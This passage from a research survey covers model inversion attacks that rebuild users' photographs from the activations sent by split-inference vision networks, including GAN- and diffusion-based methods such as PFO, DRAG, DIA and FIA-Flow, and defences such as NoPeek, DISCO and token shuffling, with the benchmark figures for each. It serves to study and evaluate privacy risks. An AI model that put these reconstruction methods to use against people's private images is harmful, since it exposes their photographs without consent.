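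Each stage gives the attacker more freedom, because StyleGAN's later blocks can turn an altered activation into an image that no latent code would produce. This helps when the real face is outside the range StyleGAN normally generates. But too much freedom again leads to unnatural images that fit the split network's activations. PFO therefore keeps the values at each stage within an ℓ₁ ball around their starting point, which means the sum of the absolute changes can't exceed a fixed limit.

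PFO reconstructed CelebA faces with PSNRs of 33.1, 27.4 and 21.8 dB at three increasingly deep splits of ResNet-18. It beat GLASS by 3.8, 1.9 and 1.5 dB, though at the deepest split its lead over a plain inverse network was only 1.0 dB.

Removing parts of the method showed more clearly where its gains come from. At the shallowest split, searching the inner layers without the ℓ₁ limit added 3.9 dB, and the limit added another 0.9 dB. At the deepest split, the inner search alone added only 0.5 dB and made LPIPS worse, while the limit added 3.1 dB. Unlike shallow activations, deep ones don't retain enough information about the image to guide a search without the limit.

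The same team also attacked ResNet-152, a much deeper classifier, using 224-by-224-pixel faces from CelebA and FaceScrub, another celebrity dataset. PFO beat GLASS by 2.3 to 3.3 dB at the first two splits. At the third, its lead was 0.2 dB on CelebA and 0.5 dB on FaceScrub. Without gradients from the client's layers, PFO's PSNR on ResNet-18 at the first split fell from 33.1 to 19.3 dB. Like rMLE, PFO needs a separate search for every image.

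### When the generator has never seen anything like the input

The search can return only images that the generator can produce. In the two-pixel example, suppose the true image is (0.2, 0.8), so the attacker again sees a sum of 1.0. If the generator can produce only (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the search returns one of these. Both match the activations perfectly, so the attacker can't tell that the result is wrong. In a real network, the search returns the image the generator can produce whose activations come closest, which may not be the one that looks most like the original. Dong and colleagues give the example of a husky that comes back as a different breed of dog, because the generator fills in a plausible dog where the activations don't specify which one.

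Qiu and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the generator trained on other CelebA faces with one trained on FFHQ, whose photographs vary more in age, ethnicity and background. The table gives the PSNR in decibels and includes likelihood maximisation, which uses no generator, for comparison.

| Attack | Generator's training faces | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLASS | CelebA | 29.3 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
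| GLASS | FFHQ | 27.9 | 23.4 | 17.9 |
| PFO | CelebA | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| PFO | FFHQ | 31.9 | 24.9 | 18.9 |
| Likelihood maximisation | none | 28.9 | 24.0 | 19.1 |

The loss grows with depth, since the generator has to fill in more when the activations are deeper. With the FFHQ generator, GLASS had a lower PSNR than likelihood maximisation at every split. At the two deeper splits its LPIPS, where lower is better, was much better (0.34 against 0.51 at the deepest), so its faces were more convincing but further from the originals pixel by pixel. Someone trying to identify a person from such a face could easily be misled.

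Li and colleagues found a similar drop for GLASS++, from 26.6 to 24.0 dB after block 3. Also searching over the generator's weights recovered only 0.3 dB. StyleGAN is also suited to centred, upright faces. To handle rotated and uncropped photographs, Li and colleagues included in the search the small grid from which StyleGAN starts, which is normally fixed.

FFHQ and CelebA contain only faces, which share one layout, while photographs of objects vary far more. Qiu and colleagues tested PFO on objects by using a generator trained on CIFAR-10 to attack a classifier of CINIC-10 images, which belong to the same ten classes. PFO's PSNR was 16.8 dB at the first split and 14.0 dB at the third, where GLASS had 13.7 dB. The third-split scores are not far above what a plain grey square would get. Li and colleagues had tried GLASS on the same pair of datasets and judged the results more vivid than an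 inverse network's and close to the originals in content, which is a weaker claim than saying that GLASS recovered the photographs.

Attackers can often reduce this problem by choosing a generator that suits the service, and StyleGANs trained on faces are free to download. This is harder with a general-purpose vision model, whose users may send any kind of image. *DRAG* compared its diffusion attack with GLASS, using one generator for faces and another for everything else in GLASS, but a single diffusion model for both in its own attack.

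## 2024 to 2026: diffusion and flow models against deep vision networks

Since 2024, attacks have usually used public diffusion models as their generative prior. These models were trained on millions of varied photographs, so the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of picture to expect.

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Its training takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

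x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the noise level *t* rises from 1 to *T*, α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_T is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, does this on a compressed code for the image, and a decoder turns the finished code into pixels.

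### Steering one generation towards the smashed data

Without guidance, a diffusion model produces a plausible image at random. The attacker wants one whose activations match the smashed data *z*. Bayes' theorem splits the problem into two parts:

gradient of log p(x_t | z) = gradient of log p(x_t) + gradient of log p(z | x_t)

The noise predictor supplies the first term on the right, which points towards more natural images. The second term points towards images that would produce *z*, and a white-box attacker can approximate it using the client's layers. This method, called guided diffusion, needs no further training, so the same downloaded diffusion model can help attack any network whose weights the attacker knows.

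Wa-Kin Lei, Jun-Cheng Chen and Shang-Tse Chen, who presented *DRAG* at the ICML conference in 2025, built their attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Starting from pure noise, it works down through 250 noise levels. At each level it does the following:

1. Estimate the clean image. The client's layers learned from clean photographs, so their output for a noisy image is unreliable. With ε̂ for the predicted noise, rearranging the mixing formula gives x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t.
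2. Run the estimate through the client's layers and measure its distance from *z*. For a vision transformer, the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between matching tokens, averaged over all tokens.
3. Backpropagate this distance to the noisy code. The attack limits the gradient's size and smooths it over successive rounds with Adam.
4. Take one denoising step. Such a step normally adds some fresh random noise, and DRAG replaces part of it with a push that reduces the distance. By default it mixes four parts noise with one part push, then rescales the mixture to the length that the noise alone would have had.
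5. Add a little noise to return to the same level, and repeat. After 16 rounds, move to the next level.

The rescaling keeps each step at about the right size for the noise predictor. A stronger push would match the activations more closely but could make the image less natural, while one that is too weak leaves the generation unguided.

The early estimates are rough. For a pixel with a true value of 0.8 and a noise value of −1, the noisy value at α_t = 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 = −0.466. If the network predicts −0.9 for the noise, the estimate is (−0.466 + 0.779) / 0.5 = 0.63, which is 0.17 too low. At α_t = 0.81, the same error in the predicted noise would shift the estimate by only 0.05. Guidance at high noise levels can therefore determine little more than the layout, and the fine detail comes later.

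### Results on CLIP and DINOv2

Lei's team attacked public vision encoders, including a CLIP model, trained to match photographs with captions, and DINOv2, trained without labels. They used 10 images from each of three datasets: MSCOCO (everyday scenes), FFHQ (faces) and ImageNet. The table gives the results for CLIP-ViT-B/16 as MS-SSIM, then LPIPS, for which lower is better.

| Attack | After layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
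|---|---|---|---|---|
| rMLE | 0.861 / 0.09 | 0.689 / 0.26 | 0.496 / 0.51 | 0.388 / 0.59 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 0.974 / 0.02 | 0.860 / 0.08 | 0.668 / 0.21 | 0.256 / 0.60 |
| GLASS | 0.909 / 0.06 | 0.711 / 0.14 | 0.385 / 0.43 | 0.240 / 0.58 |
| DRAG | 0.950 / 0.04 | 0.903 / 0.05 | 0.797 / 0.10 | 0.674 / 0.19 |

After layer 3, likelihood maximisation, which searches the weights of an untrained network, did slightly better than DRAG. The activations there determine the image almost completely, so a strong prior adds little. It may even do slight harm, because Stable Diffusion's decoder can't reproduce every photograph exactly. With 30 images, the small gap could also be chance, but the gaps at layers 9 and 12 are much larger.

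Layer 12 is the last layer of this encoder, so a client that splits there runs the whole vision network on its device. Some systems that answer questions about pictures feed the output of a frozen public encoder into a language model, and a server that received that output could attack it in this way. On DINOv2's last layer, DRAG's MS-SSIM was 0.76, compared with 0.45 for the best older attack. The gap was smaller at the last block of a convolutional version of CLIP, where DRAG scored 0.52 and the best older attack 0.44.

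GLASS did about as well as DRAG on faces. On other photographs, its reconstructions from deep layers had obvious artefacts, even when the target came from ImageNet, which its generator was trained on. At CLIP's last layer, DRAG took 33 minutes, GLASS took 21 with the face generator and 97 with the ImageNet one, and rMLE took 7.

### Starting from an inverse network's guess

The table leaves out the strongest older method. Lei's team trained a plain inverse network on half of ImageNet's training images, and at layer 12 it beat DRAG on MS-SSIM. The activations of CLIP's last layer evidently keep most of a photograph's layout, which the older search methods failed to recover. In *Position Matters* (2026), Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi trained a similar network on another vision transformer and got an average SSIM of 0.70 over 11 split points, as long as the tokens arrived in their original order.

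DRAG++ combines the inverse network's layout with DRAG's sharpness. It takes the inverse network's blurry image, adds noise up to 30% of the way through the noise schedule, and runs DRAG from there. The noise covers the blur but leaves the large shapes visible, so the diffusion model keeps the layout and redraws the fine detail.

After layer 9, DRAG++ scored slightly higher than the inverse network on MS-SSIM (0.822 against 0.819) and much lower on LPIPS (0.09 against 0.30), where lower is better. After layer 12, its MS-SSIM of 0.73 was slightly behind, but its LPIPS of 0.17 was better than that of either method alone. Unlike DRAG alone, DRAG++ needs a set of training images.

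### Training a diffusion model on the activations

DRAG needs the client's weights to compute its gradient. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DIA*, a paper from a workshop at the CVPR conference, gave the activations to the diffusion model directly, which requires only queries. For each training image, the attacker obtains its activations *z* from the client's layers, adds noise to the image and trains a network to minimise

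‖ε̂(x_t, z, t) − ε‖²

The network learns to predict which noise to remove from the noisy image and the activations. During an attack, it starts from pure noise and takes 1,000 denoising steps with the victim's activations as input. No step checks whether the result would reproduce those activations.

Chen and colleagues found that reconstruction quality depends heavily on how the activations enter the network. Image generators commonly take in extra input through cross-attention, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of that input. DIA instead uses a companion network to process the activations and feed them into the main network's layers at matching resolutions. On a CIFAR-10 classifier split after its fourth convolution, replacing cross-attention with the companion network raised the SSIM from 0.51 to 0.94.

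The classifier had the same design as the one He and colleagues attacked in 2019. Chen and colleagues trained on 40,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels and compared DIA with a plain inverse network. After the fourth convolution, DIA's PSNR was 31.8 dB and the inverse network's was 23.4 dB. Drawing at random from the images that fit the activations gives twice the squared error of returning their average, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. DIA draws such an image and still scored 8 dB higher, so the inverse network was far from the best possible average. Its blur at that layer came mostly from its own limits and only partly from missing information. After the sixth convolution, DIA scored 19.8 dB and the inverse network 19.5 dB.

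When Chen and colleagues trained DIA on Tiny-ImageNet, leaving out every category that might overlap with CIFAR-10, the SSIM fell from 0.939 to 0.934 after the fourth convolution and from 0.50 to 0.48 after the sixth. The prior had not been trained on CIFAR-10's classes, so most of the detail in the reconstructions from the fourth convolution must have come from the activations.

### Searching for the starting noise

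Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, kept the diffusion model fixed and searched for the noise from which it should start. With D(v) for the image that the model generates from starting noise *v*, and *f* for the client's layers, their white-box attack solves

v* = argmin over v of [ ‖f(D(v)) − z‖² + TV(D(v)) ]

This resembles GLASS's search over StyleGAN's input. Each of the 1,500 iterations generates a whole image in 20 denoising steps, so one attack takes 30,000 steps. DRAG instead adjusts a single generation while it runs, which takes 4,000 rounds.

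Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of their search on ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier: a search over pixels without an image prior, a search over the codes that a decoder like Stable Diffusion's turns into images, and the full search. The table shows the SSIM for each on 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Search over | After layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
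| Codes, decoder only | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Starting noise, full diffusion model | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

At layer 36, the decoder alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. It has learned to turn compressed codes into natural images, which rules out most of the static-like inputs that make a pixel search fail.

Their black-box version trained a network on 4,096 pairs to turn activations into starting noise, and reached an SSIM of 0.67 at layer 36. They also attacked video by reconstructing four frames, taken half a second apart, together. Because the frames show nearly the same scene, the attacker can penalise differences between their starting noises. This raised the SSIM by 0.39 on average in the white-box attack. Activations streamed from a camera may therefore reveal more about each frame than activations from a single photograph would.

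Chen and colleagues found vision transformers easier to invert than convolutional networks, but Zhang and colleagues found them harder. The two groups tested very different models. Chen and colleagues cut a 32-by-32 image into 64 patches and represented each by at least 192 values, so even their smallest model's activations had four times as many values as the image. In the usual ViT-base, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the activations and the image have the same number of values. The extra values in Chen and colleagues' models make it easier for the network to carry the image along unchanged.

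Chen and colleagues' transformer scores also vary in ways depth and data do not explain. After the sixth block of the small model, training on Tiny-ImageNet gave a PSNR 11 dB higher than training on CIFAR-10 itself, so randomness in training may account for some of the differences.

### FIA-Flow: a few thousand pairs and one step

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) introduces FIA-Flow, which is also a black-box attack but needs few training pairs and generates the image in a single step. FIA-Flow divides the work between two modules.

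The Latent Feature Space Alignment Module (LFSAM) turns the smashed data into a code of the kind that Stable Diffusion's decoder expects. With *A* for this module, *E* for the encoder that compresses an image into a code and *Dec* for the decoder, training minimises

‖A(z) − E(x)‖² + ‖Dec(A(z)) − x‖₁

where the second term adds up the absolute pixel errors. Decoding A(z) directly gives a blurry image with the right layout, as squared error would lead one to expect.

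The second module, Deterministic Inversion Flow Matching (DIFM), corrects this code. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries a starting point to a finished image along a straight line. The starting point is usually pure noise, but here it is A(z):

c_t = (1 − t) · A(z) + t · E(x)

On this line the velocity is always E(x) − A(z), and the network *v* learns to predict it. The attack then takes the whole journey at once:

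ĉ = A(z) + v(A(z), 0)

If *v* were trained on squared error alone, it would learn the average correction, and the images would be blurry again. Ren and colleagues therefore add a loss that compares the decoded image with the original by LPIPS and pixel error. The network is Stable Diffusion 2.1 with frozen weights and a small set of trainable additions, which helps explain why so few examples are enough.

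They trained on 4,096 ImageNet photographs, 0.32% of the training set, and tested on 1,000 others. They measured PSNR and how often a ResNet-50 classifier assigned the reconstruction to the original's class. The table shows the effect of adding the second module when the victim is ResNet-50, which has four stages.

| Split in | Alignment only: PSNR | Class accuracy | Both modules: PSNR | Class accuracy |
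|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 29.9 dB | 64.3% | 30.0 dB | 71.3% |
| Stage 2 | 29.6 dB | 63.8% | 29.7 dB | 71.0% |
| Stage 3 | 26.4 dB | 32.0% | 26.3 dB | 69.8% |
| Stage 4 | 20.4 dB | 4.4% | 20.3 dB | 36.8% |

Accuracy hardly fell between the first and third stages, so a client could run most of ResNet-50 without hiding what its photographs show. In the fourth stage, accuracy was 27.7% with 128 training pairs, 31.1% with 256 and 27.7% with 1,024, so differences of a few points mean little here.

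The attack also worked on other kinds of network. From the last block of DINOv2, 42.8% of reconstructions kept their class, and from a late layer of YOLO11n, a small object detector, 23.6% did. Ren and colleagues compared FIA-Flow with Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, two methods based on untrained networks and an inverse network for AlexNet. They did not run DRAG, DIA or Zhang and colleagues' attack, so their results do not show whether FIA-Flow beats other diffusion attacks or only needs less computation.

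### Vision-language models as judges of leakage

Pixel scores do not measure what a stranger could learn from a reconstruction. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS with human annotators' judgements and found that the scores could rate a recognisable image as better protected than an unrecognisable one.

Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a model that can describe pictures, instead of human annotators to describe each original image and its reconstruction. They then used a second prompt to check whether the two descriptions match in their main objects and scene. The consistency score is the share of pairs that match. BERTScore separately measures how similar the two descriptions are in meaning.

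The consistency score depends heavily on the judge. The supplement to *What Your Features Reveal* reports that FIA-Flow's score in ResNet-50's fourth stage was 18.0% with GPT-4o-mini and 66.2% with Qwen2-VL-72B. Both judges ranked FIA-Flow first, so the score can help compare attacks, but neither number is a usable estimate of how many photographs leak. The similarity score differs little between successful and failed reconstructions. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from that stage never kept the original image's class but still scored 0.860, compared with 0.902 for FIA-Flow.

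The judges may also give higher scores to invented detail. When FIA-Flow took ten steps instead of one, GPT-4o-mini's consistency score rose from 18.0% to 38.3%, while class accuracy stayed at 37% and PSNR fell by 1.1 dB. Ren and colleagues interpret the higher scores as greater privacy exposure, but the activations were the same in both cases, and the extra steps may only have made the pictures easier to describe.

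In one example from the supplement, GPT-4o-mini labeled a reconstruction consistent with the original photograph even though the reconstruction had lost identifying details. The original shows people at an outdoor sports event, and the model's description of it names a university and an energy company from the logos on their shirts. Its description of the reconstruction mentions blurred faces and text that "may represent team names or slogans". An attacker would have learned that the user photographed a sports event, but not which one.

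### Recovered detail and invented detail

FIA-Flow's second module receives only the blurry code A(z), so it can't add information about the user's photograph. Yet class accuracy in the fourth stage rose from 4.4% to 36.8%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The correct classes must already have been present in the code, in a form the classifier couldn't recognise until the image looked sharp. Finer details, such as individual hairs or leaves, probably came from Stable Diffusion's training.

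Bayes' theorem shows when a prior outweighs the evidence. Suppose the user photographs a green stop sign. Under the prior, red stop signs are 1,000 times as common as green ones, while the activations favour green by 50 to 1. The combined odds are 20 to 1 for red, so the attack returns a convincing red sign. If the activations favoured green by a million to one, the attack would return a green sign. In principle, exact activations determine the colour, because only an image that matches them perfectly can be right. But guided diffusion stops at an approximate match, so it behaves as though the activations were noisy.

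Lei's team measured how much DRAG depends on its prior by replacing Stable Diffusion with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms. At layer 12 the MS-SSIM fell from 0.67 to 0.40, almost the same as the 0.39 that rMLE got with a smoothness rule. At layer 9 DRAG scored 0.54, below the 0.67 of likelihood maximisation, which uses no trained generator. The results mainly show DRAG's dependence on its prior, which accounts for nearly all of its advantage at layer 12. Lei's team instead presents them as evidence that the attack is robust, because DRAG still had the best score at that layer.

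The activations leaked the same information in both tests, but the attacker with the broader prior could use more of it. Stable Diffusion also helped recover the photograph's actual layout. MS-SSIM compares the reconstruction with the original photograph, so an invented layout would have lowered the score.

A text prompt can supply even more outside information. Zhang and colleagues chose photographs with simple backgrounds and gave the diffusion model a matching description, such as "blue sky" or "a piece of grassland". At layer 48 of ResNet-50, the SSIM rose from 0.03 to 0.54. But pictures of plain sky look much alike, and the researchers report no score for images generated from the prompt alone, so it is unclear how much the activations contributed. When they described a photograph as showing a yellow pickup by the road, the reconstruction did not improve, and the vehicle's shape, texture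 and position were wrong. An attacker could try several descriptions and keep the one whose image best fits the activations. Using the activations to test guesses takes much less information than reconstructing the image from them alone.

Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, studied the same question for an attack that recovers training images from gradients with added noise. They found that the attack's success depends strongly on how closely the diffusion model's training images resemble the target. Existing mathematical bounds on reconstruction did not capture this, because they assumed an attacker who either knew nothing about the data or already had the target on a list of candidates.

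Blur shows which details the activations leave open, but a diffusion attack invents those details, and they look just like the recovered ones. An attacker could try to tell the two kinds apart by running the attack several times from different noise. In the two-pixel example, where the attacker sees a sum of 1.0 and the prior allows only (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), repeated runs would return each pair about half the time. The attacker would learn that the first pixel is brighter but not by how much.

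Agreement between runs is still weak evidence that a detail came from the activations, because a model trained on bedrooms would generate bedrooms every time. Repeating the attack with a different prior is a better check. With white-box access, the attacker can also edit one detail of the reconstruction, such as a digit on a number plate, and see whether its activations match the observed ones better or worse.

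A realistic but wrong detail is therefore not evidence that the photograph leaked or that it stayed private. Even DRAG's high DINO similarity at layer 12 doesn't establish that the faces belong to the same people. A reconstruction could harm a user by correctly revealing a hospital ward, or by inventing a face that resembles somebody else. To show that a particular fact leaked, researchers would have to test for that fact, for instance by checking how often a reconstructed face leads to the right person in a large set of photographs. They would then have to compare the result with what the prior achieves without activations.

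## 2020 to 2026: defences for image activations and how they were tested

A defence has to give the server enough information to classify a photograph but not give an attacker enough to rebuild it. Training a network to classify images already discards some detail, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders showed. Around 2020, researchers began deliberately training networks to discard more, or hiding the detail under noise. Most of these defences worked in their designers' own tests, but stronger attacks later recovered much of the detail that had seemed lost, often because the original tests had used attacks that didn't account for the defence.

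### Training the client's layers to hide the image

NoPeek, which Vepakomma and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a term to the training loss. With *f* for the client's layers, *f*₂ for the server's, *x* for the images and *y* for their labels, the network minimises

ρ · dCor(x, f(x)) + CrossEntropy(f₂(f(x)), y)

Here dCor is distance correlation, a measure of whether two sets of data share the same pattern of similarities, and ρ sets how much accuracy to give up for privacy. It stands in for mutual information, the usual measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is hard to compute for images. To compute dCor for a batch, put the images in the columns of a matrix *X* and their activations in the columns of *Z*, and subtract the average from each. Then

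dCor = Tr(XᵀX · ZᵀZ) / √( Tr((XᵀX)²) · Tr((ZᵀZ)²) )

XᵀX is a table of how similar each pair of images is, and ZᵀZ is the same table for their activations. The result is 1 when the two tables match up to a constant factor, and near 0 when similar images don't tend to have similar activations.

A low dCor does not mean that the image is gone. Suppose the activations contain one very large number that encodes the class, along with a faint copy of the whole photograph. The large number dominates the similarities, so dCor is low, but an attacker who knows the weights can amplify the faint copy. The effect may be milder in practice. When Lei's team attacked networks trained this way in *DRAG*, the mismatch between a candidate's activations and the real ones was much smaller than in unprotected networks, apparently because training had made the activations of different images more similar. This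 makes it harder to guide a search for the image, but an attacker with exact activations can still use small differences.

Another approach trains the client's layers against a simulated attacker. Li, Rakin and colleagues, in *ResSFL*, applied it to split federated learning, in which several clients train in parallel and average their copies of the client's layers. With *h* for an inverse network, the objective is

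min over f, f₂ · max over h of [ CrossEntropy(f₂(f(x)), y) + λ · SSIM(h(f(x)), x) ]

Training alternates between the inverse network, which learns to rebuild the images as accurately as possible, and the client's layers, which learn to make that reconstruction fail while keeping the classification accurate.

This takes a lot of computation on the client, where the inverse network has to run because it needs the private images. A strong inverse network needs 76 million operations per image, over three times as many as the client's own layers. The images are also exposed during the early passes through the data, because the client's layers have not yet learned to hide them. Li and colleagues therefore first train the client's layers on one powerful machine, using a different dataset, against a strong inverse network. They also add a bottleneck that narrows the activations to a few channels.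 The clients start from these weights and continue with a small inverse network, which they update only every fifth step.

### Adding noise and removing channels

*Shredder* (2019) keeps the network's weights fixed and learns the noise. Offline training adjusts a collection of Laplace distributions (similar to the normal distribution, but with a sharper peak and heavier tails) to balance lost information against lost accuracy. At inference time, the device draws a fresh sample and adds it to the activations. In 2020, He and colleagues proposed dropout, which sets a randomly chosen share of the activations to zero.

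Noise protects images less well when the client sends many more numbers than the image contains. After the first convolution of the CIFAR-10 network that He and colleagues attacked, the smashed data hold about 20 numbers for every pixel value. An attacker can in effect average them, which makes the noise four or five times smaller if the 20 errors are independent. Liu and Xiong (2024) found in *Ensembler* that additive noise failed to protect the images even when it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by about 5 points. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a diffusion attack against Shredder in *From Split to Share*. Shredder's noise reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.8% to 92.4%, but the attack's SSIM fell only from 0.95 to 0.78. On CelebA faces, accuracy fell by half a point and the SSIM fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

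DISCO, by Singh and colleagues, removes whole channels. A small extra network *p* looks at the activations of each image and chooses which channels to set to zero. Its training resembles the contest in ResSFL:

min over p of [ max over h of ( −‖h(z′) − x‖ ) + ρ · CrossEntropy(f₂(z′), y) ],  where z′ = p(f(x))

The client's and server's layers are also trained to classify correctly from the channels that remain. The client can change the share of channels it removes between inferences.

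### Better inverse networks

Li and colleagues compared older defences with their own on a VGG-11 classifier of CIFAR-100 photographs, with two layers on the client. They gave the server inverse networks of four sizes. The table shows the mean squared error of the reconstructions, with the older defences at the strongest setting tested. A higher error means more privacy.

| Defence | Accuracy | Error, smallest inverse network | Error, best inverse network |
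|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | – | 0.005 |
| Laplace noise | 58.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Zeroing small activations | 50.4% | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Distance correlation | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Bottleneck alone | 58.0% | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| ResSFL | 67.5% | 0.072 | 0.050 |

With distance correlation as the defence, the reconstruction error was 0.051 for the smallest inverse network and 0.019 for the best, so testing only the smallest would have made the images seem well protected. Zeroing the small activations reduced accuracy by 18 points and did not change the best attacker's error. None of the older methods produced an error above 0.02 while reducing accuracy by less than 5 points.

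ResSFL did, with a one-point loss of accuracy, but the result is less general than the table suggests. Its reconstructions still had an average SSIM of 0.547, far above the 0.3 that He and colleagues had taken as the limit for recognising an image. The small loss of accuracy also comes from a single case, in which the client's layers had first been trained on CIFAR-10. When the same layers were reused to recognise faces in FaceScrub, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.2%, and the reconstruction error was only 0.021. On MNIST digits the error was 0.003, so the defence gave almost no protection.

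The attackers in that comparison mapped the protected activations straight to pixels. In 2022, Yang and colleagues added a step in between, which they called sensitive feature distillation. The attacker needs to query the protected client and to have images from the same distribution as its training data, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Train a shadow model of the whole network on these images without any defence. Its early layers produce clean activations.
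2. Run the images through the protected client, and train a distiller network to turn each set of protected activations into the shadow model's clean ones for the same image.
3. Train an inverse network on the distiller's output, alternating with step 2.

Like FIA-Flow's second module, the distiller can't add information about the victim's photograph. It helps because it learns from the clean activations which spatial patterns to detect. The table gives the SSIM on CelebA faces with a ResNet-50 split after its second block. Without a defence it was 0.785.

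| Defence | Inverse network alone | With the distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Training against an attacker | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Laplace noise | 0.289 | 0.500 |
| Dropout | 0.416 | 0.591 |

Aligned faces look alike, which inflates these scores. The SSIM was still about 0.38 after the first fully connected layer, where neither attack recovered much from a protected network. Judged against that score, the ordinary inverse network recovered little more than a generic face from the second block, while the distiller recovered a good deal more.

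Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of each defence on CIFAR-10. With a VGG-16 split after its first block, mild training against an attacker gave 83.1% accuracy and an SSIM of 0.945, the same as with no defence. The strongest setting gave 76.5% accuracy and an SSIM of 0.309, which the distiller raised to 0.490.

The distiller gained almost nothing at deep split points, and Yang and colleagues repeated the 2019 advice to keep at least one fully connected layer on the device. Both times, the advice was based on attacks without a generative prior.

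### A diffusion attack on NoPeek and DISCO

GLASS, an attack that searches with StyleGAN, reconstructed faces despite several defences, including DISCO, Shredder and training against an attacker. DISCO and NoPeek resisted it best, so Lei's team used them to test their diffusion attack, *DRAG*. They fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 to classify ImageNet photographs with each defence in place, and assumed that the defender knew about the attack. For NoPeek, for example, they measured distances between activations the same way the attack does.

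The table gives the classification accuracy and DRAG's MS-SSIM at the last layer, with each defence at its strongest setting.

| Network and defence | Accuracy | MS-SSIM | MS-SSIM, ignoring pruned channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 79.9% | 0.67 | – |
| CLIP, NoPeek | 77.9% | 0.45 | – |
| CLIP, DISCO | 78.0% | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2, none | 83.8% | 0.76 | – |
| DINOv2, NoPeek | 83.2% | 0.50 | – |
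| DINOv2, DISCO | 82.9% | 0.57 | 0.76 |

DISCO at this setting sets half the channels to zero. The attacker runs candidate images through the client's layers without pruning, so half of the target values are wrong and pull the search away from the true image. On CLIP, this made the attack fail outright. But pruned channels have visibly smaller values than the others, and when Lei's team skipped the channels with a low average magnitude, the MS-SSIM rose from 0.08 to 0.46. On DINOv2, it returned to the level of the undefended network, so the defence lowered accuracy by a point without protecting against DRAG.

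NoPeek worked better. On CLIP it reduced the MS-SSIM from 0.67 to 0.55 at its mildest setting and to 0.45 at its strongest, with a 2-point loss of accuracy. But 0.45 is higher than the 0.39 that the older white-box attack rMLE achieved on CLIP with no defence. The reconstructions' DINO similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.93 without NoPeek. These figures come from 30 images. They may understate the leak, because an inverse network had beaten DRAG on MS-SSIM at this layer of the undefended CLIP, and Lei's team did not report results for one trained on the protected activations.

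These networks lost far less accuracy with NoPeek than the VGG-11 in Li and colleagues' comparison, which lost 5 to 6 points. Lei's team started from large pretrained networks and fitted a classifier to them before adding a defence, because accuracy fell sharply if the classifier still had random weights when the defence was added.

### Shuffling and dropping patch tokens

Vision transformers allow a defence that needs no training. The client first adds to each patch token a position embedding, a vector that marks where the patch belongs. The transformer's layers then treat the tokens as an unordered set, so the client can send them in random order without changing the server's answer on a task such as classification. The client can also leave out some tokens, which saves bandwidth but usually lowers accuracy slightly.

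Shuffling the tokens defeats any attack that relies on the first token coming from the top left corner. It reduced the average SSIM of reconstructions from the inverse network that Leggio and colleagues trained on ViT-B/16, which has 196 patch tokens, from 0.70 to 0.25.

However, each token still carries traces of its position embedding. Lei's team trained a small classifier to guess a token's original place from the token alone. At CLIP's last layer it was right 21.4% of the time, against 0.5% for random guessing, and its guesses were on average 2.3 patches off. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best pairing between two lists, to give every token a different place. rMLE and likelihood maximisation still failed. GLASS and DRAG did worse than on ordered tokens, but some of their images kept the main features of the originals. The test also covered a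 client that dropped half its tokens. Lei's team show example images for this test but report no scores.

Leggio and colleagues' attack, SARA, handles both tricks in three stages:

1. A small transformer reads all the tokens together and predicts each one's place. If two tokens claim the same place, the attack keeps the one with the more confident prediction.
2. A second network fills in the tokens for empty places. It learned to do this from activations with random tokens blanked out.
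3. An ordinary inverse network turns the completed grid into an image.

A linear classifier that judges each token separately was nearly perfect in the early layers but much worse in the deep ones, while the transformer, which reads the tokens together, stayed accurate throughout. When shuffling was the only defence, SARA's reconstructions were about as good as those from ordered tokens at most split points.

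Dropping tokens protects better because it removes information. Leggio and colleagues chose how many to drop using a score that combines accuracy and reconstruction error and gives accuracy more weight. With the split after the fourth layer, that meant dropping 40 tokens after each layer, so the client sent only 36 of the 196 patch tokens. Accuracy stayed close to that of the full network. For a ViT-B/16 trained to classify, SARA's reconstructions became much worse only at the last split points. For MAE-B/16, which has the same architecture but learned by filling in hidden patches, the SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every depth. The remaining tokens evidently contained a lot of information about their neighbours.

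Their own defence removes the position embeddings from the client, then retrains the client's layers one at a time to reproduce the original network's output, leaving the server's layers unchanged. This destroys information that shuffling alone preserves. Without position embeddings, a photograph and a copy with its patches rearranged produce the same set of tokens, so an attacker who receives them in random order has to work out the arrangement from the content of the patches. That content still gives hints, since sky usually belongs at the top.

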